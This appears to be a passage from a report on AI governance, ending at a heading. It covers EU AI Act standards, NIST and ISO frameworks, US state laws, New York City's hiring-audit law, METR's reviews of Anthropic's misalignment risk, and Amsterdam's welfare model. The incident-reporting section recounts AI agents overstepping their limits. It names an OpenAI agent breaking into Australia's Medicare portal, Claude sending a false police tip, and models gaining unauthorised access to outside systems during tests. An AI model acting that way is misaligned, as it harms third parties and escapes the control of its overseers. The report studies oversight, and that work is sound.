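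Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and security. The European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these requirements into procedures. Experts in a joint committee write each draft, outsiders can comment on it, and national standards bodies vote on the final text. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but not with any others, as the Commission noted in its request for standards.

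Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider who uses another method must show from scratch that it satisfies the law. A provider who follows the standard can cite it as evidence of compliance, though an authority can still prove that a particular system breaks the law.

The check before sale is a conformity assessment. The provider of hiring software carries it out internally, signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods. Some other systems need an outside assessor (a notified body). Among the sensitive uses, this requirement currently applies only to biometric systems such as facial recognition, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure.

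### Article 9 in a provider's file

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to manage risks continuously throughout an AI system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and evaluate others that emerge after release. It must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards against those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before release, using measures and thresholds it has set in advance.

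Residual risk is the danger that remains. Article 9 requires it to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but doesn't specify who decides or what level is low enough.

The draft standard for this duty, prEN 18228, sets it out as a series of records. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version sent out for comment in May, builds on product safety and takes its definition of a "risk management file" from the standard for medical devices. The table follows a hypothetical provider of the supermarket's software and uses the earlier figures, in which 20 of 50 capable applicants with an employment gap and 40 of 400 without one score below 60.

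| Step | Article 9 | Draft standard | Entry in the provider's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Consider intended use and foreseeable misuse | Analyse each | Recruiters should read every application, but a customer might leave low scorers unread |
| Hazard | Identify foreseeable risks | Link hazards to scenarios and harms | Low scores for employment gaps could cost capable people an interview |
| Acceptable risk | Residual risk must be acceptable | Provider sets objective criteria | The shares of the two groups scoring below 60 may differ by at most 5 percentage points |
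| Test | Use thresholds fixed in advance | Write a test plan and report | The shares are 40 and 10 per cent, so the software fails |
| Control | Start with design, then add safeguards and information | Apply a hierarchy of controls | After retraining, the shares are 14 and 10 per cent. The instructions warn against a cut-off |
| After release | Use monitoring data | Collect and review information, then act | Customers report how many applications they leave unread |

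In this example, retraining reduces the number of capable people with a gap who score below 60 from 20 to 7. The provider records those 7 as residual risk and declares it acceptable under its own criterion. If that criterion had allowed a difference of 35 percentage points, the original software would have passed, and the file would have looked just as complete. The draft requires providers to set criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

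This makes sense because no single number would suit both hiring software and a surgical robot. The draft also includes annexes on the evidence behind such criteria and on fundamental rights, but these are informative, meaning a provider can comply with the standard without following their advice.

Article 9 also leaves out part of the supermarket's hazard, because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The provider can warn the supermarket not to leave low-scoring applications unread, but can't make recruiters open them. The Act separately requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. But the supermarket is exempt from the Article 27 assessment, so the software and the cut-off might never be examined together.

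### The linked duties

Three other duties affect how useful the file is. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures and assigned responsibilities within the provider's organisation. Article 72 requires monitoring after release. If the hiring software's file relies on recruiters to catch bad scores, the provider needs evidence that they can. It also needs an employee responsible for keeping the file up to date, and data from customers to check whether the file's estimates were right.

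CEN and CENELEC are writing separate standards for several of these subjects. The draft on risk management refers to another draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which went out for comment only on 28 May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A standard on measuring and reducing bias was still at an earlier stage, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. A provider of hiring software would need to meet all of them to get the full benefit of the presumption.

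The 2026 regulation relaxed the monitoring procedure by removing the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring plans, so that providers could adapt the plans to their organisations. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

### How the timetable slipped

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. This account comes from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

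Legislators responded with Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They said late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, but Parliament adopted its own position only on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026).

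| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
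| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

The new dates matter less for systems already on the market. A provider that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements unless it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from rebuilding working products, but it could also discourage them from improving old ones. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

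By October 2026, the EU had one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, which explains an earlier draft, describes the intended benefit as a presumption of conformity with Article 17. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore show that it is well organised, but not that it has kept a particular system's risks low enough.

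The risk management standard is still unfinished. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) reported that the committee finished its draft in December 2025 and submitted it to the Commission before asking for public comments. Germany's consultation on the draft ran until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page from DIN, the German standards body. For the standard to be ready in time, the committee must still deal with comments and hold a vote, and the Commission must cite the finished standard, all before December 2027.

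### The legal effect of the Code of Practice

There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Instead, it directs providers to the Code of Practice, whose drafting caused the disputes described earlier. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but Parliament's researchers point out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

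The 2026 regulation also describes the legal effect of such codes as limited, but it lets providers rely on a code to show how they comply if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them.

The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Until then, a company that ignored both the Code and the Act risked little more than criticism.

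### NIST's framework and the ISO certificate

The United States has relied more on voluntary guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, January 2023) groups the work into four functions. At the supermarket, Govern would mean deciding who can suspend the software. Map would mean describing its purpose, its setting and the people it affects. Measure would mean comparing scores for people with and without employment gaps and checking how recruiters use them. Manage would mean choosing a remedy, applying it and monitoring the results.

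NIST extended the framework in 2024 with a profile for generative AI. As Irigoyen and colleagues describe it, the profile covers risks such as confident false statements and harmful content, and recommends pre-release testing and incident disclosure. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a revision that would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An administration can seek such a change without a vote in Congress, so the framework is easy to update, but a new administration can also remove a risk from official guidance for political reasons.

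NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify organisations that use it. Organisations that want a certificate can seek one under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. An outside certification body examines whether the organisation has policies, roles, objectives and a way of improving them. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter checks each year.

A certificate shows that the auditor found the management system in order at the time of the visit, within a stated scope that may cover only one department. It doesn't show that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe, because the auditor examines how the organisation manages its systems and usually looks at only a sample of the work. If a company has 40 AI systems, two of which have badly flawed risk assessments, and the auditor picks four systems at random, the chance that the sample includes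 neither of the flawed ones is about 81 per cent (36/40 × 35/39).

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still be useful to a buyer, because a provider without named responsibilities or a complaints process would probably struggle to correct a fault, and a competent auditor should notice that. In the EU, however, the certificate brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard. A buyer who wants to know about employment gaps should ask for the test results.

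### American state laws

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, found that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of 15 August 2026. Many of the binding rules come from states. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models, while Colorado's law covers decisions about individuals.

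California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and take account of national and international standards. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. As with Article 9, the company largely chooses its own thresholds, but under SB 53 the public can read the framework.

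New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York City has a separate law on bias audits of hiring software.

Colorado's act, passed in 2024, is closer to the EU's high-risk rules. As passed, it required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It also gave a legal defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001, both of which are voluntary. In 2025, after objections from business, legislators postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves another session to rewrite the act.

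The federal government also opposes these laws. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although a presidential order cannot itself repeal them.

### Technical committees and questions of rights

Critics of the European system object that technical committees, whose engineers can agree on how to test a brake, also end up making political decisions, such as how much unequal treatment is acceptable in hiring. The draft's annex on fundamental rights includes advice on setting criteria for acceptable interference with those rights. The draft also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which suits a product with a known failure rate better than a right that belongs to each person. In the worked example, the provider accepts that 7 capable people will still get low scores, although none of them agreed to this.

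Groups other than engineers and companies can also take part in the committees' work. ETUC contributed to the risk management draft, which explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. However, contributors have less power than the national standards bodies, which vote on the final text. Reading the risk management draft also costs at least €173.40 through DIN.

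Courts provide another safeguard. A presumption of conformity with the AI Act does not prevent a rejected applicant from suing under discrimination law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards on toy safety, partly because such standards form part of EU law. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and an applicant who doesn't know why the software gave them a low score has little on which to base a case.

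The Commission could instead write the procedures itself, as "common specifications", which the Act allows when suitable standards are missing. Elected politicians could more easily hold the Commission to account for the result. But it would still need technical experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned, so the text would draw largely on the same people's knowledge.

### Companies that assess themselves

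A provider of hiring software that carries out its own conformity assessment has an obvious interest in passing. The case for self-assessment is partly practical, because the provider has the data and the staff, while outside assessors for AI are still being organised. Requiring outside assessment of every high-risk system now would probably create a long queue. To help increase the supply of assessors, the 2026 regulation lets notified bodies that already assess regulated products examine the AI in them under certain conditions, and gives them until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act.

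Self-assessment also leaves evidence. An authority can ask for the provider's file and compare it with the system, and the signed declaration makes it harder for the provider to blame a misunderstanding. This discourages cheating only if authorities ask for the files.

Outside assessment would solve only part of the problem. An independent assessor could discover that the provider had invented its test results or never run the tests. But an assessor working from the draft standard would still start from the provider's own criterion for acceptable risk. It might challenge the evidence for a limit of 35 percentage points, but it would have no official limit to use instead.

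### Cost, delay and flexible rules

Business groups and some lawyers think the whole system demands too much. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk AI and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real". In this view, the EU should have reduced the burden instead of postponing it.

Besides changing dates, the regulation extended simplified documentation to somewhat larger companies, moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime into its own safety law, and dropped the requirement that companies ensure a particular level of AI knowledge among staff. But Articles 9 to 15 are largely unchanged, so Raposo is right that a provider of hiring software will face most of the same work in December 2027.

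Delay can harm the people the rules should protect. Suppose the supermarket receives 1,000 applications a month, and Article 9 would have led the provider to retrain its model so that 13 fewer capable people received a low score each month. Postponing the rules by 16 months then leaves 208 more capable people with low scores. The figure would be zero if the provider had planned to retrain anyway, or if it would have chosen a criterion lenient enough to avoid retraining. But enforcing the rules without standards or authorities could have produced 27 national interpretations and a lot of paperwork, with little effect on scores.

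Defenders of flexible rules see the delay as a reason to rely less on detailed law. The Commission requested its standards in May 2023, before AI agents were in wide use, and for many of the standards that request will be at least four years old when the high-risk rules apply. Voluntary guidance can change faster. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and sets no penalties for private companies. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than binding law, although a company can ignore it without penalty.

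Flexible rules work best when companies want to reduce a risk and need to know how, and less well when a company saves money by leaving the risk in place, as the supermarket does by not opening low-scoring applications. A law could keep the duty fixed and leave the procedure open to revision, which is roughly what Article 9 and its standard are meant to do. Providers would then have to manage the risks of a new kind of system, such as an agent, even before there was a standard for it. But a provider could follow an outdated standard and keep its presumption of conformity until the committee finished a new version.

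## Audits, incident reports and enforcement

A provider that assesses its own hiring software can fill in every record and still misjudge the software. An outside audit can expose errors that the provider's conformity assessment missed. Incident reports describe how a system failed in use, which audits rarely reveal. Audits and incident reports have little effect if nobody acts on them. New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since 2023 but hardly enforced the requirement for most of that time.

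### What an audit needs

An auditor needs a criterion to judge the software against. At the supermarket, this might be the earlier limit of 5 percentage points on the difference between applicants with and without an employment gap. The auditor also needs to see the scores and what recruiters did with them, because the provider's summary might leave out the rule that low-scoring applications can go unread.

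Independence means that the auditor doesn't gain from a good result. This is hard to achieve when the supermarket chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The problem is worse for internal auditors. Publication lets applicants and other experts check the work. Finally, a bad result needs a consequence, such as a fine, an order to stop using the software or the loss of customers. Without one, the supermarket can keep using the software even after the auditor proves that it is unfair.

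### New York City's bias audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The law covers tools that employers and employment agencies use to assess candidates for jobs or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains the duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city 10 business days' notice before using the tool.

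The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, generally treating a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in this example just meets the rule, but wouldn't if it selected one fewer woman. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and courts don't use it as the legal definition of discrimination.

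Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other limit. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action in response to audit results, although they must still obey anti-discrimination laws. An employer could therefore publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144. The law's designers expected publicity to discourage unfair tools, since applicants could avoid employers that used them and employers would want to avoid embarrassment.

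Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of everyone in the sample. This can miss the effect of an employer's cut-off. Suppose the supermarket's software scores 100 men and 100 women, the median is 75, and 50 people of each sex score above it. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if recruiters open only applications that score at least 60, and 10 of the men and 30 of the women score below that, they will open 90 applications from men and 70 from women, a ratio of 0.78.

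The audit would also not directly examine employment gaps, because the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. If women take more career breaks than men, the problem might show up in the figures for sex, but it would not if the people with gaps were mostly carers or former patients of both sexes.

### What missing records can hide

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. It also rejects 20 people whose sex nobody recorded. Including them would lower the ratio to 0.70 if they were all women and raise it to 0.99 if they were all men.

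| The 20 rejected people | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 (women) |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 42 of 120 | 0.70 (women) |
| Half women, half men | 50 of 110 | 42 of 110 | 0.84 (women) |
| All men | 50 of 120 | 42 of 100 | 0.99 (men) |

Six more rejected women would push the ratio below 0.8. DCWP doesn't allow auditors to use software to infer people's sex or race, which could introduce other errors, but it requires the summary to state how many people fall into an unknown category. Readers can then work out the best and worst cases.

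In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined every published audit they could find. In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex information was missing for some applicants, and several audits lacked it for far more applicants than they included. Where an audit gave the number of unknown applicants, the researchers calculated the lowest possible impact ratio for each group by assuming that all of these people belonged to that group and that the tool had rejected them. For 70 per cent of the ratios, this lowest value was below 0.8.

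The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The true number of tools that break the four-fifths rule is unknown and can't be determined from the audits.

### Why so few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices about the use of hiring software from 13. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year, up to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software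 to track applicants.

Companies can fall in the gap between 2 and 98 per cent without breaking the law. Some applicant-tracking software only stores documents, and some of the companies may not hire in New York. Others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to their tools. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. The supermarket would probably be covered because it lets low-scoring applications go unread. The rules would not cover a competitor whose recruiters treat the same score as one factor among several, and the competitor itself decides whether that describes how its recruiters use the score.

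Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell why. The employer may not use the kind of tool the law covers, may have judged its tool exempt, may never have heard of the law, may be breaking it, or may have obtained an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. Researchers therefore can't work out how many employers fail to comply, although they can count those that do.

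An employer has a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. The law's penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 might help someone bring one. If employers are keeping bad audits private, that could partly explain why the published results look fairly good.

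Industry lobbying also shaped the law's definition of a covered tool and contributed to the omission of disability, pregnancy and age, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of a study by Groves and colleagues. Groves and colleagues studied public comments on the city's draft rules and interviewed auditors, who said they had trouble getting the data they needed. Most employers rent their hiring tools from a software company, which controls the data, but the law places its duties only on the employer.

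### What the published audits contained

Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53 per cent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. In an earlier collection of 13 reports, Wright and colleagues had found that 96 per cent of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because the remaining 4 per cent amounts to about 15 low ratios, or roughly one per report. An employer can truthfully say that nearly all its ratios met the four-fifths rule even if one racial group did badly.

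Some of the audits had little connection with the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers set different cut-offs or hire for different jobs. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses. When there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data. In at least one case the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit could not measure whether the tool favoured any group.

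The standard of auditing also varied. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. One auditor "passed" tools on various standards, including when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. DCWP does not approve auditors. It bars those who have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the software company, but the employer otherwise chooses whom to hire.

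### How the city enforced the law

DCWP has mostly waited for complaints. People can use its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page to report an employer that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. The department's guidance asks them for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which she then led, did not specialize in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

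The New York State Comptroller's office examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 it called the enforcement ineffective. Its staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75 per cent of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

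The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody had fully investigated. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits and has an interest in stronger enforcement. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review could have found an employer that had published nothing.

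DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to send complaints to the right people, consult the city's technology office and check whether employers renewed their audits each year. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the problems the state auditors had found. Wright and colleagues had argued that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had that power and rarely used it.

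The department has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes make penalties under Local Law 144 more likely, but they do not yet show that employers have made their tools fairer.

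### An audit that preceded improvement

Publicity seems to have worked better for face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries and published the error rates with the companies' names. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

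| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit all improved greatly, and in the second test each did better than Amazon and Kairos, the two companies added to that test. These results are consistent with public criticism having prompted the improvements. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies may already have planned better products, and they knew what kind of photographs the researchers would use. Five companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

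The audit had practical advantages over New York's. The researchers could test the products without the companies' permission, choose their own photographs and compare competitors on the same measure. An applicant can't test the supermarket's software this way. The improvement was limited to accuracy. A tool that identifies darker-skinned women more reliably could still harm them if the police or an employer used it to watch them. Neither audit examined how customers used the products.

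### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders can test a frontier AI model through its public version, but they can't see how its developer trained it or monitors its use inside the company. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covered three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic claimed in the report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

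METR reviewed that claim in October in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because their agreement rests mainly on the models' limited abilities, it offers little reassurance about more capable ones.

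The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the company's systems. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Readers cannot verify this, but the published criticism of Anthropic makes it believable.

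METR has since had much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. A Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives more details of the arrangement. Six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

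Greater access led to more secrecy about the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that competitors could use it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Outsiders therefore get a better-informed assessment than before but are less able to check it.

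METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, so METR's review may not have prompted the statement.

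Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic effectively. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place supervisors inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

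METR's published criticisms are evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority remains, because METR can only publish its findings, not order Anthropic to change anything. Companies also grant access voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but any of them could decline the next request.

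### Incident reports that arrive late

An incident report is a notice to an authority, the people affected or the public that a system has caused harm or come close to it. Somebody first has to notice the event, recognise that it matters and tell the right people. In 2026, AI companies were slow to do this in several cases, some involving government websites.

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's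 Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police objected that the event took two months to detect and report.

Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It considered the effects minimal, but removed models' live internet access from all its internal evaluations. The agencies might have wanted to judge the effects for themselves, and notifying them would have let them do so sooner.

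Slow detection can delay incident reports more than reluctance to report does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed those cases on 30 July. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across relevant transcripts that the search had missed and found the fourth case, from January.

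Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. The scan found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. The records of the January case had existed for about seven months before anyone recognised what they contained. The outside review helped reveal the case, although METR had not been looking for it.

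Legal deadlines like those in California and New York would shorten only part of this delay. If the time runs from the day a company discovers an incident, a company that doesn't search its records never has to report anything. Companies therefore also need a duty to keep records and monitor them. The definition of an incident matters too, because a false tip that ended up as spam may not count as serious, although the same behaviour could do real damage on another website. A report to California's government also would not by itself inform the police in Philadelphia.

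The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident of its own on 4 August 2026. In 9 of 43 runs of a security test, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its security tests at the time, but has since ended that practice.

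Where reporting is voluntary, the number of published incidents is a poor guide to which organisation is safest. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds may look worse than a competitor that doesn't search at all. Requiring all companies to search and report would reduce this disadvantage, provided that a regulator could inspect their records and penalise those that failed to look.

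## All the parts in one project: Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's welfare department used almost every procedure described so far on one project, Smart Check, a model it developed from 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The department assessed the risks, took outside advice, consulted welfare clients, tested the model for bias, listed it in a public register and tried it on live applications. The city abandoned the project in November 2023. It had disclosed the model and its documentation to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, so outsiders can see much of what each procedure achieved.

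### What the city hoped to improve

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and can send a doubtful one to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, all of which can delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. His figures appear in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

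Smart Check was meant to take over the first sorting from caseworkers. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them to find a problem, and less bias than among its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

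Amsterdam's officials knew how badly such a project could go. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. It resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### A readable model and doubtful data

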